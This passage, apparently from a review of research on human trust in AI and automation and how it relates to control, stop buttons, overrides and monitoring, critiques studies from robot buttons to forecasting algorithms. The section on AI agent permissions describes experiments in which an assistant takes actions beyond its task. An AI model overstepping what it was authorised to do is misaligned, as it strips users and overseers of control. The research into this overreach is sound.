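| substitutes | tend to move in opposite directions where people choose how much control to have | stays the same, but she needs less of it |
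| mutually supporting | tend to rise together, but loosely | stays the same at first and may rise later |

The correlation between trust and control across packers cannot by itself show whether the two support each other. A positive correlation could also arise because some warehouses have both better robot arms and better buttons.

A negative correlation can also mislead. Suppose half of 100 packers trust the AI and half don't, and half of each group has a stop button, so trust and control are unrelated. If the 25 packers with neither trust nor a button refuse to work beside the arm, a researcher who surveys the remaining 75 will find that everybody who distrusts the AI has a button, compared with half of those who trust it. The correlation between trust and having a button is then −0.5, although no button has lowered anybody's trust.

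Möllering (2005), in *The Trust/Control Duality*, calls it superficial to treat trust and control as opposites, but says the idea persists in sayings such as "trust is good, control is better". He also quotes an editorial by Bachmann and colleagues, who found as many examples of trust and control occurring together as of one replacing the other. If they are right, trust and control can't in general be one construct, because then they would always rise and fall together, or opposite ends of one scale, because then one would always fall as the other rose.

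### Confidence in the outcome

A more careful argument for joining trust and control is that both are sources of confidence that a partner will cooperate. Das and Teng (1998) make this argument about strategic alliances in *Between trust and control*. Companies in an alliance work together but may also take advantage of each other, so each needs enough of this confidence. For example, a car maker might share its designs with a battery supplier because it considers the supplier honest, or because the contract lets it inspect the supplier's offices.

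Das and Teng, in *Trust, Control, and Risk in Strategic Alliances* (2001), later described trust and control as the two main factors that determine risk in an alliance. Möllering quotes a passage in which they call trust and control "two separate routes to risk reduction".

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their model of organisational trust and similarly treated control as another way to handle risk. A stop button can therefore make a packer willing to work with the arm by lowering the risk she perceives, without changing her trust in the AI.

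These authors all keep trust and control apart and join them only in their result. With an AI, that result is confidence in the outcome, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can conceal. Let *q* be the error rate a person expects of the AI, and *k* the chance, as she sees it, that somebody will catch an error in time. The risk that remains is

remaining risk = q × (1 − k)

Suppose the AI now chooses which items go into each box, and sometimes picks a wrong one. One packer expects this to happen in 2 boxes out of 100, so for her q is 0.02. The boxes reach her already sealed, so she can't correct anything and k is 0. That leaves a risk of 0.02.

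Her colleague at the next bench expects a wrong item in 10 boxes out of 100. But he can weigh each box before it leaves, and override the AI by repacking any box whose weight looks wrong. He thinks he catches 8 errors out of 10 this way. For him, q is 0.10 and k is 0.8, so the remaining risk is 0.10 × 0.2, which is also 0.02.

The two packers should give the same answer if a researcher asks how confident they are that customers will receive the right goods, even though he expects the AI to make five times as many errors as she expects. If the warehouse takes away his ability to override the AI, his risk of a wrong order rises from 0.02 to 0.10, while hers stays at 0.02.

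Asking people about the outcome can also miss a change in what they expect of the AI. If both packers expect 5 more errors in every 100 boxes after a bad week, her remaining risk rises from 0.02 to 0.07, but his rises only to 0.03 because he still expects to catch most of the errors. The more errors people expect to catch, the less their confidence in the outcome reflects their opinion of the AI.

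The formula is a simplification that treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out the trouble of repacking boxes. The expected error rate is also only one part of perceived trustworthiness, which is different from trust. But the formula still shows that equal confidence does not imply equal trust.

### Trust that includes the safeguards

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, prefer to use the word "trust" for the combination of trust and control as well. With autonomous systems in mind, they distinguish strict trust in another agent from the "global trust" a person needs before relying on what the agent does. In their view, control conflicts with strict trust but completes global trust when strict trust is not enough.

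On this account, the night engineer at the water plant has little strict trust in the AI but plenty of global trust, which his alarm and override help produce. His rating of 6 accurately reflects his global trust. Greenberg and Marble's claim that control eliminates the opportunity for trust could then apply only to strict trust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that control itself requires trust. A person has to trust the control or whoever operates it, and has to trust the other agent to behave properly under monitoring. The night engineer trusts the alarm to go off when the chlorine is wrong, so control has moved much of his trust from the AI to other equipment. He still trusts the AI to report its real doses and to stop dosing when he switches to manual. He could install a second alarm in case the first one fails, but then he would have to trust that one too.

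Castelfranchi and Falcone argue, however, that control can increase strict trust by making the other agent more willing or more effective. But control can also make the agent less reliable. For instance, if a packer keeps stopping the arm halfway through a movement, the arm might lose track of what it has already packed.

Castelfranchi and Falcone separate control that influences the agent, to prevent mistakes, from control that corrects, to prevent damage after a mistake. In the formula, influencing control lowers q and correcting control raises k. The packer expects 10 errors in 100 boxes and catches 8 of them. A supervisor could restrict the AI to items that it recognises well, which might lower the expected errors to 4 and the remaining risk to 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.008. Or she could buy a more precise scale, so that he catches 92% of the errors and the remaining risk falls to 0.10 × 0.08,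 also 0.008. Both changes make him equally confident that customers will get the right goods, but only the restriction gives him a reason to expect fewer mistakes from the AI.

It is debatable whether the restriction should count as a reason to trust the AI more. Mayer and colleagues would not say that an employee trusts a coworker who behaves well only to avoid punishment by a powerful manager. By the same reasoning, the packer's higher expectations may reflect trust in the supervisor who chose the setting. The restriction would more naturally count as one of the AI's own qualities if the manufacturer had built it in permanently. A researcher who reports that control increased trust in an AI should therefore say whether the control changed what the AI does or only what happens after it makes a mistake.

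### Trust and control as a duality

Möllering thinks trust and control should not be separated even as two sources of confidence. He objects that researchers such as Das and Teng define trust by what one party expects of the other, but control by the limits it places on the other. Because these definitions concern different things, the connection between trust and control seems puzzling.

He starts instead with a single problem, how people come to expect good things of others who could harm them. He calls this expectation trust if it rests on the other party's good will, and control if it rests on the rules, contracts and other social structures around that party. He argues that because people always act within these structures, but are never fully determined by them, nobody can form such an expectation from good will alone or from structures alone.

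His example is a book deal from 1999. Heiner Lindner, the head of a German publishing house, was negotiating with Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister. According to a diary that Lindner later published, they agreed on the deal by telephone, and he was happy to wait a few days to sign the contract. The customs of the trade seemed to protect him, because honest publishers stop bidding once an author has accepted an offer. But they could help him only if Lafontaine honoured them, so Lindner was also counting on Lafontaine's good will. The agreement in turn strengthened his belief in that good will, and he wrote that there could hardly be a better relationship of trust between a publisher and an author. Soon afterwards he lost the book and accused Lafontaine of dishonesty, which Lafontaine denied.

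Möllering concludes that trust and control form a *duality*, meaning that each assumes, refers to and helps to create the other. Since neither can make a person certain, people also need what he calls *suspension*, a leap of faith that sets the remaining doubt aside. For example, when Lindner asked himself whether Lafontaine would break his word, he answered that he couldn't really imagine it.

Möllering rejects the claim that trust and control are one construct. He insists that neither can be reduced to the other, and he criticises researchers who treat trust as a kind of control or control as a kind of trust. His coin analogy also suggests a case for measuring them separately. Although a coin always has two sides, one can wear down faster than the other, and a record of only the average wear would miss the difference.

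The duality causes more trouble for experiments than for questionnaires. An experimenter wants to change control, keep everything else the same and see whether trust changes. If the two always shape each other, she can't treat control as an independent variable. Möllering concedes that people who insist on testing hypotheses will find his view hard to apply. He thinks it is better suited to detailed description of how expectations develop over time. That makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. The book deal shows how trust and control can shape each other in one man's mind, but it can't show that they always do.

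The theory also fits an AI poorly. In Möllering's theory, control consists mostly of pressures on the other party, whereas a stop button is a power the packer herself has. Trust, in his theory, depends on the other party's benevolence, and a robot arm has no good will for her to count on. We could adapt the theory to compare the limits engineers have programmed into the arm with the choices the AI makes within them, but this would still leave out the stop button, which is what a researcher studying the packer's control wants to know about.

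### Whether trust reduces the need for monitoring

Researchers on human-AI teams have taken up the idea that trust can substitute for control. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for how trust develops when a person and an AI work together for a long time. They cite De Jong and colleagues' analysis of many earlier studies and write that trust limits the need for time-consuming control and monitoring in all-human teams. They expect trust to play a similar part in human-AI teams, where early on it should make people willing to rely on the AI, give it authority and avoid monitoring it unnecessarily.

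This claim is about the control a person exercises. Trust may lead a packer to watch the robot arm less, but it gives her no reason to have her stop button removed.

The substitution can also keep confidence in the outcome steady while trust changes. Suppose the packer who weighs his boxes finds fewer errors than he expected and, after a month, lowers his estimate from 10 errors in 100 boxes to 4. He then weighs fewer boxes and estimates that he catches only half of the errors. The remaining risk is 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02, the same as before. A researcher who asked only about the outcome would conclude that nothing had changed, although the packer now trusts the AI more and checks it less.

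If a person's trust in the AI is misplaced, his override will catch fewer errors than before, just as a stop button protects a packer less once she looks away from the robot arm. McGrath and colleagues warn that such misplaced trust can be catastrophic, so they too want calibrated trust, which may mean trusting the AI less.

They also allow monitoring to build trust. In their framework, a team works through repeated rounds, and the results of each round affect trust in the next. Close monitoring may help people form appropriate trust at first and become less necessary later. So in the first week, trust may grow fastest among the packers who monitor most, while six months later, those who trust most may monitor least. Two researchers studying the same warehouse at these different times could correctly report opposite correlations between monitoring and trust.

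McGrath and colleagues present all this as a framework for others to test. They caution that processes from human teams may not carry over to teams with an AI, and call for experiments to find out. For example, a human colleague may resent a teammate who checks everything she does, which could damage the trust between them, but the robot arm will not resent having its work checked with the scale.

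### Responsivity

Chiou and Lee connect trust and control in another way, through a quality of the AI that could improve both. They argue that automation researchers have mostly pictured a person supervising a capable machine, so that designers mainly have to give the person the right information at the right time. They agree that information matters, but point out that people sometimes have to make hard decisions while uncertain, and that too much information can tire them into leaving the work to the machine. They therefore propose a *relational* view, which treats the person and the AI together as the smallest unit worth studying.

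That quality is responsivity, the AI's ability to anticipate what people need. They expect people to trust an AI partly because of how it responds to their intentions and reasoning in the moment. The same responses should contribute to meaningful human control, which requires a system to act in line with people's reasons. They have five working criteria:

- *Ability*: the AI has the information, time and equipment it needs for its task, and gives timely notice when it does not.
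- *Human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and preferences, notices when she has missed a signal, and then alerts her or acts.
- *Collaboration*: it is clear who does what, and the AI takes the initiative when that suits the situation.
- *Contextualization*: the AI keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities, and takes account of feedback from the person.
- *Prioritization*: it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person beside it.

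The last criterion shows that trust and meaningful control can both increase while the user's own control decreases. Imagine that the packer wants to leave the heavy boxes until after lunch, but a hospital needs them by noon. A responsive AI would have the arm start on them now. The packer may trust the AI more for getting the boxes out on time, and the warehouse's managers may find that it follows their reasons better. But she has less say over which boxes go first, so she should give a lower rating to an item such as "I decide what the arm does next".

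Responsivity could also make trust and perceived control correlate even if neither affects the other. If the AI warns the packer before every sudden movement, she may both trust it more and feel more in control. That correlation wouldn't justify measuring both with one score, just as memory and mood need separate measures even though a good night's sleep can improve both.

So far, little evidence shows that responsivity has these effects. Chiou and Lee describe a pilot project in which experts listed 15 issues that might affect an operator's trust in a machine and grouped them under the five criteria. To check the list against published research, the team ran 16 database searches, which returned 2,981 relevant titles, and selected 315 for full review. They report substantial support for each criterion, although some issues, such as the importance of feedback, were much easier to support than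 others. They had found no publications that pointed to anything missing, but the review was still under way.

At that stage, Chiou and Lee had yet to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and test it in a study with human participants. Among other things, the study would have to show that the scores measure responsivity. They intend the tool to cover both the machine's trustworthiness and the team's effectiveness. Even if it works, it will rate how well the AI responds, so a researcher who wants to know whether the packer trusts the AI will still have to find that out from her.

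### When to measure trust and control together

None of these arguments shows that trust and control are the same thing, and several depend on the two being different. For example, trust can replace monitoring, or grow out of it, only if they are distinct. Evidence that trust and control influence each other is a reason to measure them separately, because a single score can't show which one changed first or whether one rose while the other fell.

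A joint measure is right when the question is about the whole arrangement. A driverless taxi company, for example, may want to know how many people would book a ride. Its passengers will get the AI together with the staff who watch over the cars, so the company can reasonably ask, "How confident are you that this service would get you home safely?" If it asked about the AI alone, people would be rating a service that nobody plans to offer. A joint measure also suits a warehouse that wants to know whether its packers would accept an accurate AI without a scale or a cheaper one with a scale.

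The joint score is misleading when someone uses it to make a decision about one part. After a rating of 6 out of 7, the taxi company might dismiss the staff who earned it, just as a manager might remove the packer's button. After a rating of 2, the company wouldn't know whether to improve the AI's driving or hire more people to watch it.

A researcher who asks about the parts separately can still combine the answers later. She can ask the packer how many boxes in 100 the AI would get wrong, and how many of those errors he would catch. If he answers 10 and 8, she can work out that he expects 2 wrong boxes to leave the warehouse. Had she asked only how many wrong boxes would leave, he would have answered 2, and she couldn't tell from that how many errors he expects the AI to make.

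## Experiments that changed control and measured trust

Since warehouses with good stop buttons may also have good robot arms, a survey of packers can't show how the buttons affect trust. An experiment avoids this problem by giving control to one randomly chosen group of people and not to another. If the groups differ in trust by more than chance would explain, the cause is either the control or something that came with it. Researchers have run such experiments with robots, forecasting algorithms and, more recently, AI agents, and in most of them something else did come with the control.

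### A robot that turned at the press of a button

The result that Greenberg and Marble questioned comes from two papers by Ullman and Malle, *The Effect of Perceived Involvement on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2016) and *Human-Robot Trust: Just a Button Press Away* (2017). According to *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Glikson and Woolley (2020), a small robot adjusted its path either by itself or after the participant pressed a button. Participants who pressed the button reported more trust in both the robot and future robots.

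Glikson and Woolley say that these participants controlled the robot. The 2016 title mentions only "perceived involvement", a weaker and probably safer description, because a person can be involved in what a robot does without having much power over it.

How much power the button gave the participant depends on what the robot would have done if she hadn't pressed it. If it would have stayed on its old path, she decided whether and when it turned. If it would have turned anyway, she had no power over the outcome, though she may have believed she did. Nothing in the summary suggests that she could stop the robot or choose its new path, as she could with a full override. So the experiment is better evidence about taking part in a robot's actions than about being able to overrule it.

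What the participant stood to lose also matters. The robot arm can injure the packer. If a small robot takes a wrong turn and the participant loses nothing, her rating may show what she expects of the robot, but it is weak evidence of how much she would risk by relying on it.

### Why the button might have raised the ratings

Participants whose press helped the robot may have rated the joint success, including their own part in it, when they were asked to rate the robot.

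Another possibility is that they understood the robot better. Participants who had just pressed a button knew why the robot turned, while a robot that turns by itself may seem to do so for no reason. A third is that pressing the button made people feel in control, and they gave a higher rating because they felt at ease. The night engineer at the water plant does something similar when he rates "this system" at 6 because he can override it.

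Finally, participants may have become more willing to be vulnerable to the robot itself. This is compatible with the explanation that they understood the robot better, since understanding a machine better can be a good reason to trust it more. Credit and a feeling of control, however, don't give a person any reason to expect better of the robot.

Three changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Some participants could watch someone else press the button. Others could have a button they never needed because the robot stayed on course. The researchers could also take the button away from participants who had used it, then ask how much they would trust the robot on its next run.

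| If the higher rating comes from ... | Watching somebody else press | Having a button but never needing it | After losing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| credit for one's own part | no increase | no increase | falls back |
| better understanding | increase | no increase | stays up |
| a feeling of control | no increase | increase | falls back |

A real change in trust would show in the last column, because a person who has come to trust the robot should still trust it after the button is removed. The table is simplified, since people who lose the button may resent it and rate the robot lower for that reason. The researchers could allow for this by telling everyone at the start that the button is only for the first run.

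Asking participants how much control they felt would be useful, but it would not replace these comparisons, because success can raise ratings of both control and trust.

The higher trust in future robots could still come from credit or the feeling of control. Participants had not yet helped or controlled any of those robots, but they may have imagined that future robots would have buttons too. Asking about "a robot like this one that adjusts its path by itself" would have ruled out that interpretation.

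### When somebody else holds the controls

The packer's button gives control to the packer, but a robot can also be controlled by someone the user never meets, and there is no reason to expect this to have the same effect. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, a 2015 paper on the humanoid robot iCub, cites seven earlier studies for the claim that users feel more confident in an interaction when a human controls the robot. That may be true even if users don't think any better of the robot. For example, a nervous passenger in a self-driving taxi may feel safer on learning that an employee is steering the car remotely, and also conclude that the AI isn't good enough to drive.

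Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, tested whether people's trust in a robot depends on whether they think it is acting autonomously. The 33 participants each visited a house and imagined it belonged to a friend who was away. Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked them to show an identity document, feed the friend's cat and fill its water bowl, play Sudoku and dance. The researchers told 16 participants that Pepper was acting independently and the other 17 that a human operator was controlling it. In fact, an experimenter controlled Pepper in both groups to keep its behaviour consistent.

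Afterwards, participants rated Pepper on an 8-point questionnaire that Ullman and Malle had developed since their button experiment. These are the average ratings, with the probability of a difference at least as large if the two descriptions had no effect (the *p-value*):

| Pepper is ... | Told it was autonomous | Told it was remotely controlled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.04 |
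| capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |

Only the difference in sincerity is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought Pepper was autonomous would give the higher rating for sincerity about 71% of the time, counting a tie as half. For ethical behaviour the figure is 51%, close to the 50% we would expect if the groups did not differ.

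The ratings of sincerity could have changed alone, since Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* reported evidence from 798 participants that the four qualities are distinguishable parts of trust. But running four tests also makes a chance finding more likely. If the description had no effect and the four ratings were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0125, and the result for sincerity is then no longer significant.

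The other three results are weak evidence that the description made no difference. With groups of 16 and 17, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread), and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. For sincerity, one standard deviation was roughly 1.3 points. If capability ratings were spread about as widely, the experiment would probably have missed a real difference of 0.75 points, the size of the difference observed. All four averages were higher in the group that believed Pepper was autonomous.

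The groups differed in ways besides their beliefs about control. To make the story convincing, the researchers showed the second group the control room, and before each task the operator came to adjust the robot and announced that it was ready. Seeing a robot need five check-ups may make people doubt its abilities, regardless of who they think controls it. By chance, the second group also scored higher on conscientiousness, a personality trait that Fallahi and colleagues link to following rules.

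The participants' behaviour gave no clearer answer. In the first group, 13 of 16 people showed their identity document, compared with 12 of 17 in the second. The figures were 13 and 11 for filling the cat's bowl, and 7 and 8 for dancing. None of the differences was significant. The researchers suspect that some participants did as Pepper asked because they saw it as their role in an experiment, in which case the behaviour shows little about trust in either group.

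Even a larger experiment would have to establish whether people were judging Pepper or its operator when they rated its sincerity. Somebody who shows her passport to a remotely controlled robot is showing it to a stranger in another room. If she rates the robot as less sincere, she may distrust the stranger, or she may think a robot controlled by someone else can't be sincere. In either case, we can't infer what she would think of a robot she controlled herself, so a result opposite to that of the button experiment doesn't contradict it.

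### Choosing an algorithm and thinking well of it

An older and better-known line of research gave people control over forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, started from the finding that people often refuse to use an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. They asked participants to predict students' results in a standardised test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Each participant chose whether to rely on her own forecasts or a statistical model's, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

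About a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose to use it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, or when they could change half of the forecasts.

Participants who could adjust the model were offered a different choice from those who couldn't, so the result doesn't show that control made people trust the model more. Suppose a participant expects her own forecasts to miss by 16 points on average, and rejects a model that misses by 17.5. She then learns that she can adjust the model, and thinks she could bring the average error down to 15 by correcting its worst mistakes. She should now choose the model, although her opinion of it hasn't changed. She has accepted the model plus her own corrections, much as the night engineer accepts the AI plus his override.

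A second experiment makes this explanation less likely, at least for some participants. Dietvorst and colleagues varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts, and about as many people chose the model with a limit of 2 points as with a limit of 10. With a 2-point limit, our participant would need to move seven out of eight forecasts in the right direction to get from 17.5 to 16, and even then she would only match her own forecasts. Few people can have expected to adjust forecasts that accurately. The researchers conclude that participants wanted some control over the outcome rather than a lot of it.

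Wanting some control isn't the same as trusting the model, either. A packer who dislikes having no say might agree to work beside the arm if she could slow it down by 2%. By agreeing, she would be relying on the arm, and her manager would learn that a small concession was enough to persuade her.

The third experiment comes closer to measuring an opinion. Participants who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. Satisfaction mostly reflects the participant's own experience. The belief that the model is better belongs to perceived trustworthiness, but it also compares the model with the participant. It can therefore become more common because people think better of the model or because they think worse of themselves, for instance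 after discovering how hard it is to improve on a forecast. Separate ratings of confidence in the model and in oneself would show which had changed.

The effect on choice has held up reasonably well. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion*. They too found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could change its results, even slightly. Letting people influence the algorithm's inputs had only a limited effect.

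Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, also mostly confirmed the original finding. They gave some participants control over the process too, letting them shape the model before it made any forecasts. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its inputs did not. Control over both the process and the outcome worked no better than either alone.

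Some kinds of control worked much better than others, and combining two kinds added nothing, which is hard to explain if control works simply by making people feel more powerful. Findings about one kind of control, such as adjusting a forecast, may therefore not hold for another, such as stopping a robot arm. These replications concern whether people use an algorithm, so they strengthen the evidence about reliance but don't show how much people trust what they use.

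### Control that comes in a package

Designers rarely add control to a system and change nothing else. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a robot coach, which differed in transparency, in user control and in whether the robot was proactive. The average trust ratings were:

| Transparency | User control | Proactive robot | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
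| low | yes | no | 4.46 |
| high | yes | yes | 4.81 |
| low | no | yes | 3.96 |
| high | no | no | 4.10 |

The two versions with user control both scored higher than the two without it, averaging 4.64 compared with 4.03, a difference of about 0.6 points. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.25 for transparency and 0.1 for proactivity, so control appears to matter most. Transparency and proactivity are balanced in the control comparison, because each level of control appears once with high transparency and once with low, and once with a proactive robot and once without.

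But three features with two settings each make eight possible versions, and the experiment used only four. In the two versions with user control, the robot had either both transparency and proactivity or neither. In the two versions without user control, it had only one of them. Perhaps people dislike a robot that takes the initiative without explaining itself, which would lower the rating of 3.96 whether or not they had control. The researchers can't use the four averages to separate an effect of control from an effect of having only one of the other two features. To do that, they would need the missing four versions, such as a proactive robot with low transparency that gave people control.

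If those versions confirmed the effect of control, one explanation might be that giving people control can itself be evidence of good character. The ratings suggest this because trust followed much the same pattern as how appropriately people thought the robot treated their privacy. If a robot coach lets its users make decisions about their privacy, they may reasonably infer that its makers respect them. They would then have a reason to think better of the makers, and perhaps of the robot, even if they never used the control. The packer could draw a similar conclusion if the arm's manufacturer had built in the button without being asked, but she would have less reason to if the law had required it.

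Researchers can also build the confusion into their measure of trust. In *Do it my way!* (2023), 17 participants rated both their trust and their comfort at different levels of control over a robot's behaviour. The design treats comfort as a hidden variable behind perceived trust. People tend to be more comfortable around machines they trust, so this is reasonable when control stays the same. It is risky when control changes, because a stop button can make a packer comfortable with a robot arm she distrusts.

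In that experiment the same people also experienced more than one level of control. This design needs fewer participants, since each person serves as her own comparison. But it makes the difference in control easy to notice, and participants who guess what the researchers are looking for may adjust their ratings to fit.

### Permission for AI agents

Users often control an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails or changing files, by deciding in advance what it may do or by approving its actions one at a time. The agent can still disappoint them by doing a permitted task badly or by doing something they never authorised. A permission screen helps mainly with the second problem, since it can stop an agent from sending an email but won't improve the email's wording. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people who knew chatbots well but had little experience of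 handing tasks to an agent, examines, among other things, which of these problems makes users dissatisfied.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment on permission interfaces with 121 complete submissions before exclusions. Each participant's record covered 18 actions by an AI assistant, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it. Afterwards, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered feeling in control, willingness to use the interface for a real assistant, effort, uncertainty about their choices, and how well they understood what each decision allowed.

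None of the five statements is about trust in the assistant. The one about willingness comes closest, but it is about the interface. Someone who thought the assistant was reckless could strongly agree with it, because a good permission screen matters most when the assistant is reckless.

Participants also reviewed the actions and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain, but the list included only actions that the assistant had carried out. Suppose two participants face the same 18 actions, and both are happy with the 11 necessary ones and dislike the seven excessive ones. If one blocks all seven excessive actions and the other blocks nothing, the first approves of 11 out of 11 listed actions and the second of 11 out of 18, or 61%. Because the result depends on what participants block, the review is a sensible measure of how well an interface protects people but would be a poor measure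 of how far they trust the assistant.

An experiment of this kind could also measure trust with a few more questions. Participants could estimate how many of the assistant's next 18 actions would go beyond the task if nobody checked them, and say whether they would let it work on their own email with the permission screen switched off. The first question would measure part of their opinion of the assistant, and the second their willingness to be vulnerable to it.

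A person who approves every action an assistant takes could feel more in control than a person who lets it run, yet trust it less. The first person sees each attempt to overstep, while the second may notice only some of the results. A score that averaged the ratings of control and trust could hide both differences.

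## Monitoring and taking over as measures of trust

A researcher who doubts what trust ratings mean can watch what people do instead. She might count how often the packer looks at the robot arm or presses the stop button, and score fewer looks and presses as more trust. This avoids the risk that the packer misreads a survey question. But the method infers trust from how much control people exercise, so anything else that makes them check or step in less will also look like trust.

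### Running a milk plant by hand

Much of the evidence for using monitoring and takeovers to measure trust comes from simulated factories. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments in which people supervised an automated process and could run it by hand instead. Participants mostly used the automation when they trusted it and ran the process by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

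Participants' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. A harmless fault should not have changed participants' confidence in the outcome, so this is good evidence that they were rating the automation and not that confidence.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurisation plant for a replication. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, while hotter milk burns and cooler milk returns to the vat. Participants always controlled the heater themselves, but they could either type in the pump's flow rate or let the pump set it automatically. After each run they rated their trust in the pump.

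Lee analysed data from nine students, after excluding three whose plants had shut down. Higher trust was correlated with more time in automatic mode (0.31) and fewer manual adjustments (−0.48). Trust accounted for only about 10% of the variation in automatic use (0.31²). Lee reports both correlations as statistically significant, but the calculation treats all 324 runs as independent, even though each student did 36 of them.

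Three of the nine ran the pump only by hand, and three used only the automatic mode. Their time in automatic mode was always 0% or 100%, so it couldn't reflect any change in their trust from one run to the next.

On average, participants used the automatic pump 64% of the time, compared with 12% in Muir and Moray's study. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, when the original participants ran the plant. But participants also said in interviews that they found the task hard and expected the automatic pump to score better than they could. Their use of the pump may therefore reflect their opinion of their own ability as much as their opinion of the pump.

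In its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the published version of this replication as failed. The failure concerns which beliefs about the pump best predict trust at each stage. The link between trust and use did replicate, though in a very small group.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994, studied how operators choose between manual and automatic control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants in the 1992 experiment ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control manually or automatically. Lee and Moray eventually explained the choice by saying that operators tend to use the automation when their trust in it is greater than their confidence in their own ability, and to take over when their self-confidence is greater.

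Suppose two operators at a milk plant both rate their trust in the automatic pump at 7 out of 10. One has run pumps by hand for years and rates her self-confidence at 9. The other finished his training last week and rates his at 4. Trust minus self-confidence is −2 for her and +3 for him, so she will probably take over and he will probably leave the pump alone. A researcher who measured trust by counting takeovers would conclude that he trusts the pump more. If he practised until he was as confident as she is, he would probably take over more often, and the researcher would conclude that he had lost trust in the pump, although he would still rate his trust at 7.

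Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) call this measure relative trust and used it in a face-matching experiment, reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. They asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 95% of the time. Before using the system, they rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10.

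Relative trust did predict performance. It correlated at 0.32 with the share of their possible improvement that people achieved. Trust alone correlated at only 0.18, and self-confidence at −0.17.

The prediction is better partly because people deciding whether to accept an answer compare the system with themselves. It may also be better because some people give high ratings to everything. Those who trusted the system more also tended to be more confident in themselves (a correlation of 0.29), and subtracting one rating from the other removes some of what the two ratings have in common.

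However, the subtraction discards the level of trust. A person who rates the system at 8 and herself at 6 gets the same relative trust score, 2, as one who rates the system at 4 and herself at 2. The measure may therefore be better than a trust rating for predicting what people will do, but worse for measuring how much they trust the system.

Performance is also a poor guide to how often people overrule a system. Eight participants accepted all 40 of its answers and scored 95%. Another eight overruled it four times each, correcting both of its errors but also overturning two correct answers, and they scored 95% too.

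People who perform better with a system's help may still miss its mistakes. When Carragher and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them, 130 said yes and 30 said no. Those who said yes improved more, but they correctly judged an average of only 1.06 of the two pairs that the system got wrong, compared with 1.33 for the others. The two groups had done equally well on such pairs without seeing the system's wrong answers. Even the trusting participants scored below 95% on average, so most of them would have done better by accepting every answer.

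### Checking whether a robot has fed the cat

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) reports an LMU Munich experiment that followed ratings and monitoring together for longer than most studies do. The 110 participants imagined going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they chose between a trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat by phone and, if the robot had failed, ask relatives to feed it. Participants who chose the jungle saw pictures and interesting facts, and those who chose the drive saw a boring video and found out whether the robot had worked.

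The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food, so it died if its owner spent all three days in the jungle. This happened to 58% of the cats. The averages were:

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
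| Checks during the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The figures for the first three weeks seem to support counting checks as a measure of trust. In the fourth week, trust fell by more than half while checks barely increased. Participants rated their trust at the end of that week, after they had learned of the failure, but they had made most of their choices before they knew about it, so the result doesn't show that checks are unrelated to trust.

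The number of checks is hard to interpret. Someone with no trust in the robot could still have kept the cat alive by checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week. Participants averaged close to that in the first week, at 3.2 checks, yet they rated their trust at 7.2 when the week ended. A researcher who assumed that complete distrust would produce seven checks a week would have read 3.2 as a fair amount of trust, when it may only have been a sensible schedule.

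Trust ratings and checks differed more clearly in another result. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot preparing food properly, while others watched it make a mess. The first group rated their trust at 6.5 and the second at 3.5, but the video had no detectable effect on how often people checked. The gap in trust had shrunk to 0.8 points by the end of the first week, so the remaining difference may have been too small to affect the checks.

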